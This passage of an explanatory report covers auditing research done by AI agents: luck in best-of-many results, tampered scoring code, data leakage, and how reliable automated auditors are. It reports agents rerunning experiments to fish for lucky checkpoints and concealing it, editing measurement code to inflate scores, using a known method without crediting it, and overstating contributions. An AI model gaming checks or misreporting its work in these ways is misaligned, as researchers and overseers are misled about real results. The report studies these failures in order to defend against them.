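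Checking a result can take longer than finding it. In another project, an agent took 42 minutes and $0.60 in model charges to improve a bound on how much noise a quantum channel can tolerate. Ganesan verified the new bound with a program written by the previous record holders, which needed about 45 minutes of computing for each endpoint. This slower check was independent of the agent, which had no part in writing the program.

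When an agent writes the checking program itself, the system gives a second agent only the problem and the proposed answer, and the second agent writes its own checker. In a search for a large error-correcting code, the two checkers agreed. The second check cost $0.19, compared with $3.46 for the search.

They also agreed on the sorting network, but both missed a mistake in the search. The agent that set up the task had entered the scoring range backwards, so the system gave larger networks higher scores. If an agent had found a working network with 179 comparisons, the system would have ranked it below the existing record and left it out of the report. No agent found one, so the mistake did no harm.

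The two checkers could show that a network with 180 comparisons works, but not that the agents had searched properly for a smaller one. A report of "no improvement" depends entirely on how well they searched. To assess that, a reader would need the records of the search, which Ganesan has not yet released for this run.

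## What can complete and consistent records still hide?

In the search for a smaller sorting network, the system scored larger networks higher, yet the two programs that checked its answer found no errors. Other projects can have similarly hidden problems even if the list of runs is complete and the paper attributes every number correctly. The agent may have reported the luckiest of many attempts, used a faulty measurement, worked with data it should not have had, or drawn a conclusion its results don't support.

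### How much of the best result is luck?

The invented paper with 36 runs reports a gain of 1.2 points for the best of ten configurations. A reader can estimate how much of that gain is luck from the spread between seeds. Runs with the same configuration have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the average of three runs has a standard error of

0.6 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.346 points

Suppose that all ten configurations are equally good and only chance separates their averages. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning configuration will therefore tend to exceed its true average by

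1.54 × 0.346 ≈ 0.53 points

This is nearly half of the reported gain. Luck may contribute more or less than this in any one study, and the configurations may not be equally good. Their averages range from 82.6% to 84.1%, a spread of 1.5 points, while chance alone would typically produce about 1.1 points. If some configurations really are better, luck probably accounts for less of the winner's gain.

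The expected luck grows with the number of attempts, although each extra attempt adds less:

| Configurations tried | Average luck in the best one (points) | Share of the 1.2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 44% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 72% |

Selection also makes a method that is no better than the baseline more likely to look better. A single configuration of such a method would beat the baseline by 1.2 points or more in about 0.7% of studies like this one, and the best of ten would do so in about 5%. The agent also tried only one configuration of the baseline. Trying more configurations can produce a real improvement as well as a lucky score, so a fair comparison would give the baseline ten attempts too.

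Readers first need to know how many attempts were made, including whole sessions. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate sessions of the same agent on the same task often level off at very different scores, and that the gaps persist even with much more computing. Someone could publish only the best of ten sessions, and its complete record would not show the other nine.

The reader also needs the rule for choosing the winner, and evidence that the agent chose that rule before seeing the scores. Choosing by test score is the worst case, because the winner may just suit that set of test questions. A fresh test set removes this advantage. But the three trained models may also be unusually good because of their seeds, and they would still be so on new questions. The best check is to retrain both the winner and the baseline with new seeds and score them once on fresh data.

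More runs also help, if they take little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), a post about agents competing to speed up the training of a small image classifier, reports scores measured over 200 runs of each solution. With that many runs, luck would be expected to add about 0.07 points to the best score among the ten invented configurations, down from 0.53.

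### Agents that reran experiments to get lucky

Agents sometimes seek out this kind of luck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

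Neither agent found anything comparable. When they struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training jobs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

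On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. These results come from a single task, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

A complete list of runs would show the reruns but not the reason for them. Careful researchers also repeat nearly identical runs to measure how much scores vary, and then report the average. A reader can detect selective reporting by comparing the reported score with the scores from all the repeats, but needs the transcript to show that the agent knew what it was doing.

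### When the measuring code is wrong

In March 2026, four people reported how their agents had done on the same challenge, sparse parity, in which a program has to work out which few of many input bits determine the answer. According to SutroYaro's *Peer Research Protocol*, one researcher's agents had rewritten the measuring code to inflate their scores instead of improving the algorithm.

Such a change can leave every record in agreement. For example, a model might answer 8,290 of 10,000 test questions correctly, or 82.9%. An agent then edits the scoring code to skip 143 of the wrong answers because they are badly formatted, which raises the accuracy to 8,290 ÷ 9,857, or 84.1%. The tracking server and the paper both show 84.1%, and anyone who reruns the code gets the same result.

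The group responded by giving everyone the same measuring code and forbidding agents to edit it. Before starting an agent, a program verifies the file's checksum and stops the work if the file has changed. The results go into an append-only log.

These measures make cheating harder, but they leave two gaps for an outside reader. An agent might edit the file and restore it between checks. The log's listed fields don't include the checksum, so an entry doesn't show which version of the measuring code produced its score.

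Scoring would be safer if a separate program did it with a copy of the scoring code that the agent can't edit. That program can record the copy's hash with every score, and the owner can publish the correct hash before the first run. A reader could then see if the baseline and the new method had been scored with different code. If the agent saved its model's predictions, the reader can also score them with independently written code, which would expose the 143 missing answers.

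Keeping the agent's method separate from the evaluator also helps. *Scientist World* (2026) describes research environments in which the method has its own folder. The evaluator and the data sit outside that folder and never import code from it, so a change to the method can't alter the score through a shared file. To prevent deliberate edits to the evaluator or the data, the owner would also have to make their folders read-only.

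A hash can show that the measuring code stayed the same, but the code may have been measuring the wrong thing. *MLS-Bench* (2026) asks agents to devise better machine-learning methods. Removing its limit on model size didn't consistently raise average performance, but it gave agents a recurring way to score higher by submitting larger models instead of better methods. The benchmark now rejects models over the limit. Readers can look for the same shortcut elsewhere if each run record includes the model's size and training time. Sol's slow method in InnovationEval shows why training time should be included.

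Unusual solutions deserve the closest inspection. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI research agents, using their code changes, commit histories and experiment journals. Only three still counted as novel after human review. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to find a new approach that worked.

Nobody can list every loophole in advance, so no standard set of records will reveal them all. A reader has to look at some of the outputs and, if possible, test the winning solution with a second measure that the agent never saw.

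### Data the agent should not have used

An agent's work can also depend on files that nobody meant it to use. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous research program that was helping to build SetScope, software for recognising songs at live shows by the band Goose. Meiklejohn supplied the goal, the recordings and the rules, while the program chose and ran the experiments. Meiklejohn abandoned the first two lines of research, called notebooks, because of serious errors.

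Both notebooks were gone from the project folder by mid-May 2026, but an inventory found 1,120 of their generated files in reusable storage elsewhere. A later notebook had loaded 131 of these files while calculating a numerical cutoff. Removing them changed the cutoff only slightly and did not materially affect the results that depended on it.

The leftover files had little effect on that cutoff, but other leftover files could matter more. A single file containing the answers to a test could completely change a result. Meiklejohn could measure the effect only after finding the files, and the program did not record where every generated file came from.

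Rerunning the code on the same machine probably would not have exposed the problem, because the code could have loaded the same 131 files again. A better test is to run it on a clean machine with only the declared inputs, where code that needs an undeclared file will either stop with an error or give a different result. A list of every file that each run opened, with the file's hash and the run that created it, would let a reader find the contamination without running anything.

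The first notebook had a different kind of contamination. The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song, and it split pairs of recordings at random between training and testing. Performance A might appear with B in training and with C in the test. No pair was in both sets, so the report showed a clean split, but the model could score well by recognising a performance from training.

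A random split of the pairs is likely to produce this kind of overlap. If a performance belongs to ten pairs and a fifth of all pairs go to the test set, the probability that it ends up in both sets is about 89%. When the program divided the data properly, the classifier did worse, although some useful signal remained. A reader can detect the error if the records list the original recordings in each set as well as the pairs.

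For the second notebook, Meiklejohn's written method reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its approach. A data file labelled the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from using them. A reader who relied on the label would have thought the test data were untouched. A log of file access would have shown that the program had opened them, and locking the recordings until the final test would have prevented it.

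A language model can also use information from its training data, which leaves no file to find. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the InnovationEval task, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any agent by starting from a partial version of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work. Owen and Bye could tell that Astra knew the method, partly because it had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

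Without that search, the records might have looked like those of a genuine discovery. Run records don't list what a model retained from its training data. The best protection is to ask a question whose answer was not public when the model was trained.

### Results that match and conclusions that don't follow

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, protected their study in this way by taking research questions from two unpublished papers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a budget of thousands of dollars. Researchers who had written the original papers then scored the agents' papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One paper received a 2 and the other a 1.

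The agents wrote code to reproduce every result, and a single script could run it all. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw model calls and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the error before the final draft. An auditor who only checked each paper's numbers against the runs might have found nothing wrong.

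One agent worked on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model's accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it is given. The agent had to design an alarm for these drops using the model's internal signals. It tried several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no alarm based on internal signals could beat methods that ignore them.

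The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent tested don't work, so the data were probably right. But the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all the others fail too.

The same paper reported that a simpler alarm beat two existing methods, but it compared them only on data that the agent had altered artificially. On data with real changes, the simpler alarm's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing). The agent had also written its own version of one of the existing methods, although the original code was public. To support the claim, the agent would have needed to run the original code on the real data.

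The other agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness or formality, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure "weak and potentially circular", because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed. The count can be correct in every run and still exaggerate the agent's control over the trait. Human ratings, or another measure that doesn't rely on the same vocabulary, would be a better test.

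The agent had also picked its five main traits by hand. According to Africa, the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. A record of the choice could show whether the agent made it before or after seeing results, but not whether five traits are enough to represent personality.

The reviewers were not neutral, since they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that agents had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They studied only two questions, though a further attempt at the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative conclusion.

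But readers can assess the main objections, because the weak reasoning is visible in the papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished TabPFN paper also objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the general claim. The agents usually responded to such criticism by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, and seldom ran a better experiment.

The agents in InnovationEval also overstated their work. They described their new mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had built on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Rerunning the experiment without the new mechanism would show how much it contributes. A literature search can show that an idea is old, and the transcript may show that the agent knew it was.

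Sometimes the records already contain the necessary test, as they did with the null controls in Fujimura's wetland study. A reader should therefore look for controls and comparisons that the agent ran but left out of its conclusion. If the agent never ran the test, someone has to run it.

Logs also help in judging a negative conclusion, because they show how hard the agent looked. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the two case studies, the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing them. The agent working on TabPFN rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed its approach again, though it had more than 100 hours left.

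## How far can automated auditors be trusted?

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on two papers. Few readers have that much time, let alone enough to check the 1,000 economics papers that Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project at the University of Zurich, generated between January and April 2026. APE therefore used language models to check them.

Readers can judge an automated auditor by its *recall*, the share of real errors it finds, and its *false-flag rate*, the share of sound items it flags as errors. They need both figures because an auditor that flags everything has perfect recall.

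### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

To measure recall, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, first wrote a codebook of the errors a policy study can contain. For example, a paper might falsely state that its data came from the US Census Bureau, or that it found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Their benchmark, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), tests whether auditors find known errors of these kinds. By September 2026, they had tested 80 combinations of models and settings.

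The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. Some of the most cost-effective auditors combined several models, most of them with openly available weights.

The 99% applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. This matters for APE because its papers seem to contain many errors. The Economist, which Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, reports that an AI verifier found at least one error in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842.

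The share of those objections that were correct is the verifier's *precision*. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess precision for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching figure for false alarms. They also found that the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

### What fixed rules and models each miss

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured false flags as well. Dong tested CrossAudit, a system that runs fixed checks and then has a model from a different company read the work. An auditing model counted as flagging an item if any of its separate readings found a serious problem. The studies were preregistered, meaning that Dong fixed the hypotheses and stopping rules before the first model call. Three of them concerned science:

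| What was checked | Auditor | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that disagree with their files | Fixed rules | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Reports and files with the same wrong result | Fixed rules | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Reports and files with the same wrong result | Model, four readings | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | Fixed rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
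| Data tables | Model, four readings | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Data tables | Both | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Scientific code | Model, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific code | Model, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The study of reports shows most clearly why an audit needs both methods. In 25 cases, Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report. A rule that traces numbers to their source can't detect this, because all three agree. The model caught 23 of the errors, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. But two of the 23 catches rested on wrong calculations.

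The model raised 12 objections to reports that were supposed to be clean. Dong's team of AI agents examined these objections and found that eight identified real defects Dong had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit label, while four were mistakes. A false-flag rate can therefore overstate an auditor's errors when the test itself contains accidental defects.

In the data study, the fixed rules came from each table's documentation. The model found errors that no rule covered, mostly swapped columns and mixed units. For example, Dong had converted one average atomic radius to ångströms, and the model flagged it because three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted. A program can compare 120 rows with one another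 more reliably than a model can by reading them.

The code study used small scientific programs, which Dong sorted into correct and defective using tests written by scientists. The result depended heavily on how Dong described the task. Dong's first instructions described a whole research problem, although each program solved only one step. After eight readings, the model had flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because they did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to focus on the single step, without changing the programs, and obtained the figures in the table.

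Extra readings also raise more false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 programs are defective. At the rates in the table, one reading would flag about six of them, along with 18 correct programs. Eight readings would flag about seven defective programs and 32 correct ones. The seven extra readings would therefore catch roughly one more defective program and raise 14 or 15 more false alarms.

Some of those alarms may be justified, because the benchmark's own tests contain mistakes. It is hard to know how many, since no person rated anything in Dong's research. An AI agent, Claude, designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction. The programs and tables were also much smaller than those in a typical research project.

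### What seven out of seven can show

*VeriLoop*, whose number tracer appeared in an earlier section, applies the same division to whole projects. Fixed rules check for untraceable numbers and suspicious code, such as results typed into a script. A model then reads the code, logs and report but can't change them. The developers tested both steps on 16 projects by two AI agents. Nine of the projects were sound and seven were defective.

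The rules blocked five of the seven defective projects without using a model. They blocked one of the five by luck, since they missed its wrong total but flagged unrelated figures that the agent had converted to other units. They also blocked two sound projects. The auditing model, running in OpenAI's Codex, caught all seven defects and approved all nine sound projects, with the same verdicts in each of three repeats.

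This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often the auditor would miss a defect elsewhere. An auditor that misses one defect in five would still catch all seven about 21% of the time. The reported 95% confidence interval for recall is 65% to 100% for the model and 36% to 92% for the rules.

The rules' score is also *in-sample*, because the developers had seen the 16 projects when they finished writing the rules. They later tried the rules on 21 new tasks designed to tempt an agent into misconduct. The agent completed 18 and behaved properly in all 18, so the test could reveal false alarms but not missed defects.

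The results also depended on how the developers labeled the projects. They first counted one project as defective because its confidence interval didn't appear in any log. After an audit, they reclassified it as sound because the report explained how the agent had calculated the interval. Under the original label, Codex would have caught seven of eight defective projects.

### Consistent judges, different verdicts

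An automated auditor can grade consistently when it repeats an audit and still disagree with another auditor. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and its grades rarely differed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same prompt and criteria. Astra had passed six of them on integrity, and Opus passed 12. The two models disagreed on eight submissions, with Opus passing seven that Astra had failed and failing one that Astra had passed.

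Both judges were highly consistent when they graded the same submission more than once. Opus gave the same verdict on 98% to 100% of the criteria, and Astra on 93% to 99%. But they agreed with each other on the overall integrity verdict for only 22 of the 30 submissions. If one had passed six submissions at random and the other 12, they would have agreed on about 17.

At least one of the judges must be wrong in each of the other eight cases, but the comparison doesn't show which, because nobody ruled on their disagreements. Opus failed fewer criteria than Astra did, by 8.6 percentage points for agents running Anthropic's models, 2.2 for those running OpenAI's and 3.8 for those running open-weight models. The larger gap for Anthropic's models could be favouritism by Opus towards its own developer's models, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in 30 submissions. The judges also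 ran in different software with different access to files.

The two judges did rank the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, so that order deserves somewhat more confidence than any particular pass rate.

Repeatability measures only random error. A judge that passed every paper would be perfectly repeatable, and one that misapplies a criterion will usually misapply it again. Taking the majority of four gradings removes occasional errors but not consistent ones.

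*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used 2,160 simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks in which agents could change a company's database. A language-model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. In 11 tasks the agent made a forbidden change, and the judge approved at least ten of them. A stronger judge approved six. A simple program that checked whether a change was expected and whether one had occurred caught all 11.

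The choice of model can also matter more than anything else about an audit. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three frontier models received the same prompt and differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they found. Readers therefore learn very little from knowing that an AI checked the research, unless the model has a known record on similar work.

### Are planted errors easier to find?

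Dong inserted the faults in the studies of results and data, and VeriLoop's developers made five of their seven defective projects by damaging sound ones. Planting errors gives researchers a reliable answer key. But a planted error often changes one thing and leaves evidence against it elsewhere. If someone changes 84.1% to 86.1% in a table, the text may still give the old figure. When an agent makes a mistake in its code, however, the wrong result can spread to the log, the table and the conclusion.

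VeriLoop's small test fits this explanation. Every model caught all five constructed defects in every repeat, but Claude Sonnet always missed one of the two natural defects, the miscalculated average described earlier. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into papers, and every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

Other tests on real errors have also given much lower scores than CRED:

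- *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors that were serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21%, though these were 2025 models.
- *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites a test on 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, in which the best system found 46.7%.
- *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them. Two verifiers each missed about 40% of the errors, even after eight attempts.
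- Alexis Akira Toda, an economist, tried several models on four published theory papers with known errors. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), none located a true error without substantial human guidance.

These figures aren't directly comparable with CRED's 99%, because the tests cover different fields and most used models older than the one that reached 99%. Finding a flaw in a long proof may also be harder than finding a mismatch between a regression and its description. But until someone tests the newest auditors on natural errors in agents' own projects, a score from planted errors is best read as an optimistic estimate.

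### Errors that authors and referees missed

An automated auditor can be useful without finding every mistake. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. These had arisen naturally, and authors and referees had missed them. The 83% doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, but a reader who followed up its reports would seldom have wasted time.

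Models can also do checks that people rarely attempt at scale. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied its workflow to 4,452 sets of code and data from five economics journals. The workflow tried to repeat each article's calculations and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A discrepancy may be trivial, so a flagged article isn't necessarily wrong. In 496 articles, the workflow also found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Schwartz worked as a contractor for Anthropic on the project.

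The Economist's comparison with human economists supports the same conclusion. The research-verification firm Refine used several frontier models, with a human check for serious errors, on 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals. It found 4,158 issues, including a grave error in one paper in ten. In another study that Cowen quotes, AI repeated the analyses in 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, but the researchers' share was larger when the models were better.

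Human referees missed most of the planted errors in the controlled trials described earlier, so they are not a demanding standard. Without an automated audit, however imperfect, many papers would probably get no audit at all.

### Do the author and the auditor share blind spots?

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. If two auditors each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they always miss the same errors, both will miss 20%, and the second auditor adds nothing. For two auditors with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

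m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims. With m = 0.2, two auditors would both be wrong 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16, or 8%, of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation, but there were still cases in which both models accepted a false claim and rejected the true one. Comparing the models' answers can't expose these errors because the answers agree.

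An auditor may share such a blind spot with the agent it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when both use models from the same family, which have similar training data and were rewarded for similar answers. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study in which two models, when both were wrong, chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time.

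Direct evidence is mixed on whether models are worse at auditing their own work. In Dong's study of scientific code, the model that had written the programs found defects with a recall 46.9 points lower than that of a model from another company. But the two models also differed in ability and settings, so the model's blind spots to its own errors may explain only part of the gap. In VeriLoop's test, however, Claude Haiku caught the natural bug in its own code in every reading, while Claude Sonnet missed it.

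Using a different company's model does not guarantee a good audit. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed one another's code, which included a correct and a wrong version of each program. Seven models, from three developers, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct versions. No model distinguished correct from wrong versions well enough to serve as the only check, at least with the information the reviewers had.

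Combining auditors works better than replacing one with another. Song found that a review by a different model didn't consistently beat one by the same model, but *VeriLoop* reports that using both raised recall from 42.7% to 56.7%. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, all the systems together caught 22 more of the 100 planted errors than the best one alone. Combining auditors also accumulates false alarms. In Dong's tests on general-purpose code, 20 readings by three models flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

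Adding more models to an audit doesn't help if none of them has the information needed to find the error. Dong's first three models all missed the same 57 defective programs, and the AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the instructions didn't specify the right output. An auditor of research needs the agent's original plan, an independent test or a trusted answer, because without one of these it may only confirm what the code does without checking whether it is correct.

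### Which checks belong to rules, models and people?

Programs should handle every question that has an exact answer, such as whether all planned runs exist, whether files match their hashes, and whether reported averages follow from the logs. A model shouldn't be able to overrule a failed check of this kind. But some rules are too strict, like the one that blocked the VeriLoop project whose interval was properly explained. The developers recommend blocking work automatically only on the code rules, which raised no false alarms, and passing suspicious numbers to the model as evidence. The number checker described earlier also works best when a model examines what the checker can't certify.

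Models are most useful for comparing the method with the code and for noticing results that are consistently wrong. They should back up each objection with something another program can run, such as a recalculation or a corrected script. Such a check would have exposed the wrong arithmetic behind some of the objections in Dong's study. It also avoids the plausible but untested objections that referees often raise when they see only the text.

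People are most needed for interpretation. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed all of Dong's reports with access to the raw records. According to Dong, it was reliable at recalculating figures but not at judging what they meant. Every report took at least three rounds to pass, and one took 21. The reviewer was still finding substantial problems in the rounds just before approval, so its approval didn't show that none remained.

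Someone also has to look at individual cases. In one of Dong's studies, the auditors read the wrong program 384 times. Automatic checks correctly confirmed that every condition contained the same program, but did not detect that it was the wrong one. The agent running the study discovered the mistake only when it noticed that a program gave exactly the output the tests were supposed to reject.

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites a survey in which reviewers and conference chairs saw value in both AI and human review. Of these respondents, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

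People should check some of the work that automated auditors approve, as well as the work they flag. If a person examines 60 approved papers chosen at random and finds no serious errors, probably fewer than 5% of all approved papers contain one. That estimate assumes the person would recognise a serious error, so an expert with access to the code and logs needs to examine at least some of the 60.

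## What does an audit cost, and what stands in its way?

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours to produce a paper. A person might spend an eight-hour day auditing one of those papers, and in that time GPT-6 Astra could write six more. Auditors therefore have to choose what to check. Looking up stored records costs very little, while expert judgment and repeated experiments can cost a great deal. Some records can't be obtained at any price.

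### Where the time and money go

Measured figures exist for only some parts of an audit:

| Part of the audit | Measured figure | What it covers or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing records | None known | Depends mainly on when the author starts |
| Storing records | 16 of 135 projects exceeded 10 GB | Complete working directories from *Into the Unknown* |
| Querying a server | None known | 37 requests for the invented paper's 36 runs |
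| Recomputing results | 20 to 73 minutes per study | The AI reviewer's whole review in Fujimura's project, including a literature search |
| Re-executing experiments | About 16 GPU-hours per training job | The average over Safdar and Saadeldin's 150 jobs |
| Human judgment | More than 100 hours for two papers | The analysis by Kirgis and colleagues |

Preparing records takes only a few extra lines of code if the code logs each run as it happens. An author who starts after finishing the paper has much more to do, because they have to work out which of several hundred files belongs to which table. Some of the information may be gone by then. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that researchers may be unable to reconstruct afterwards exactly how they used AI. An author has to prepare the records only once, but without them every reader who checks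 the paper has to match the files to the tables again.

Re-execution takes much less compute if the reader repeats only selected runs. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Repeating one configuration with three seeds would take about 48, or 2% of the total.

Auditing a company takes far longer than auditing a paper. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent the autumn of 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

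A language model can review a paper's text for a few cents, and the price of automated checks keeps falling, but someone still has to test the model's objections. A review also costs more when the model reads the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge grade 30 submissions, they could afford to have 26 graded only once. The judge's reported consistency of 98% to 100% therefore comes from the other four submissions.

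### When the files are too big to check

The same researchers tried to run their number checker on all 135 submissions, and it completed 102. Of the rest, 15 ran past a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes because their result files were very large, 16 exceeded the system's 10 GB storage limit, and two failed. Three of the 102 contained no numbers to check, which left 99 papers with results.

The checker produced results for only 19 of the 45 papers (42%) by the three agents that passed the integrity gate at least once, compared with 80 of the 90 papers (89%) by the other six agents. The limits therefore removed most of the work by the agents with the best integrity marks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for each agent could shift if very large projects report results differently.

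Such limits could also let an author avoid the check by saving enormous files. An auditor should report an unfinished check as unfinished and never count it as a pass.

Authors can prevent most of this trouble by separating small files from large ones. In the hand-labelled sample, every traceable number had a match outside the bulk data. A package of summary tables, logs and configurations would probably let the checker do nearly the same work. Trained models and individual predictions could go in a separate archive for readers who want to recompute the scores.

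### How many numbers does a reader need to check?

The 99 papers contain 147 eligible numbers each, on average. A reader doesn't have to trace them all by hand. If a share p of the numbers is wrong and the reader checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one wrong number is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% are wrong, 30 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

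The calculation also works in reverse, from a clean sample to a limit on the error rate. If 9.5% of the paper's numbers were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only 5% of the time. A reader who checks 30 numbers and finds them all right can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 10%. When every check is clean, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately this limit.

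Rare errors take much more work to find:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula overstates how many checks a short paper needs, because it ignores that each check leaves fewer numbers on the list. If three of 147 numbers are wrong, 93 checks are enough.

These figures assume that the reader draws the numbers at random from the whole paper, including the appendices. The reader should draw them after the author has frozen the paper and its records, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen numbers.

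They also assume that the reader recognises every wrong number. A reader who recognises only 80% of them has a 92% chance of catching one in 30 checks. If those 30 checks find no errors, the reader can conclude only that the error rate is below about 12%.

Wrong numbers often come in groups, for instance when a script fills a whole table from the wrong run. This doesn't affect the calculation if the reader draws each number separately. But if the reader picks one table and checks all 30 of its numbers, the reader learns little about the rest of the paper.

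If an audit finds one error in 30, the overall rate could still be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Finding out how the error arose is more useful, because a typing mistake may affect one number, while a script that reads the wrong file may have affected every number it inserted.

If one number out of 147 is wrong, a random sample of 30 will miss it four times in five, and it could be the number in the abstract. So the reader should trace every number that supports the main conclusion and draw the random sample from the rest.

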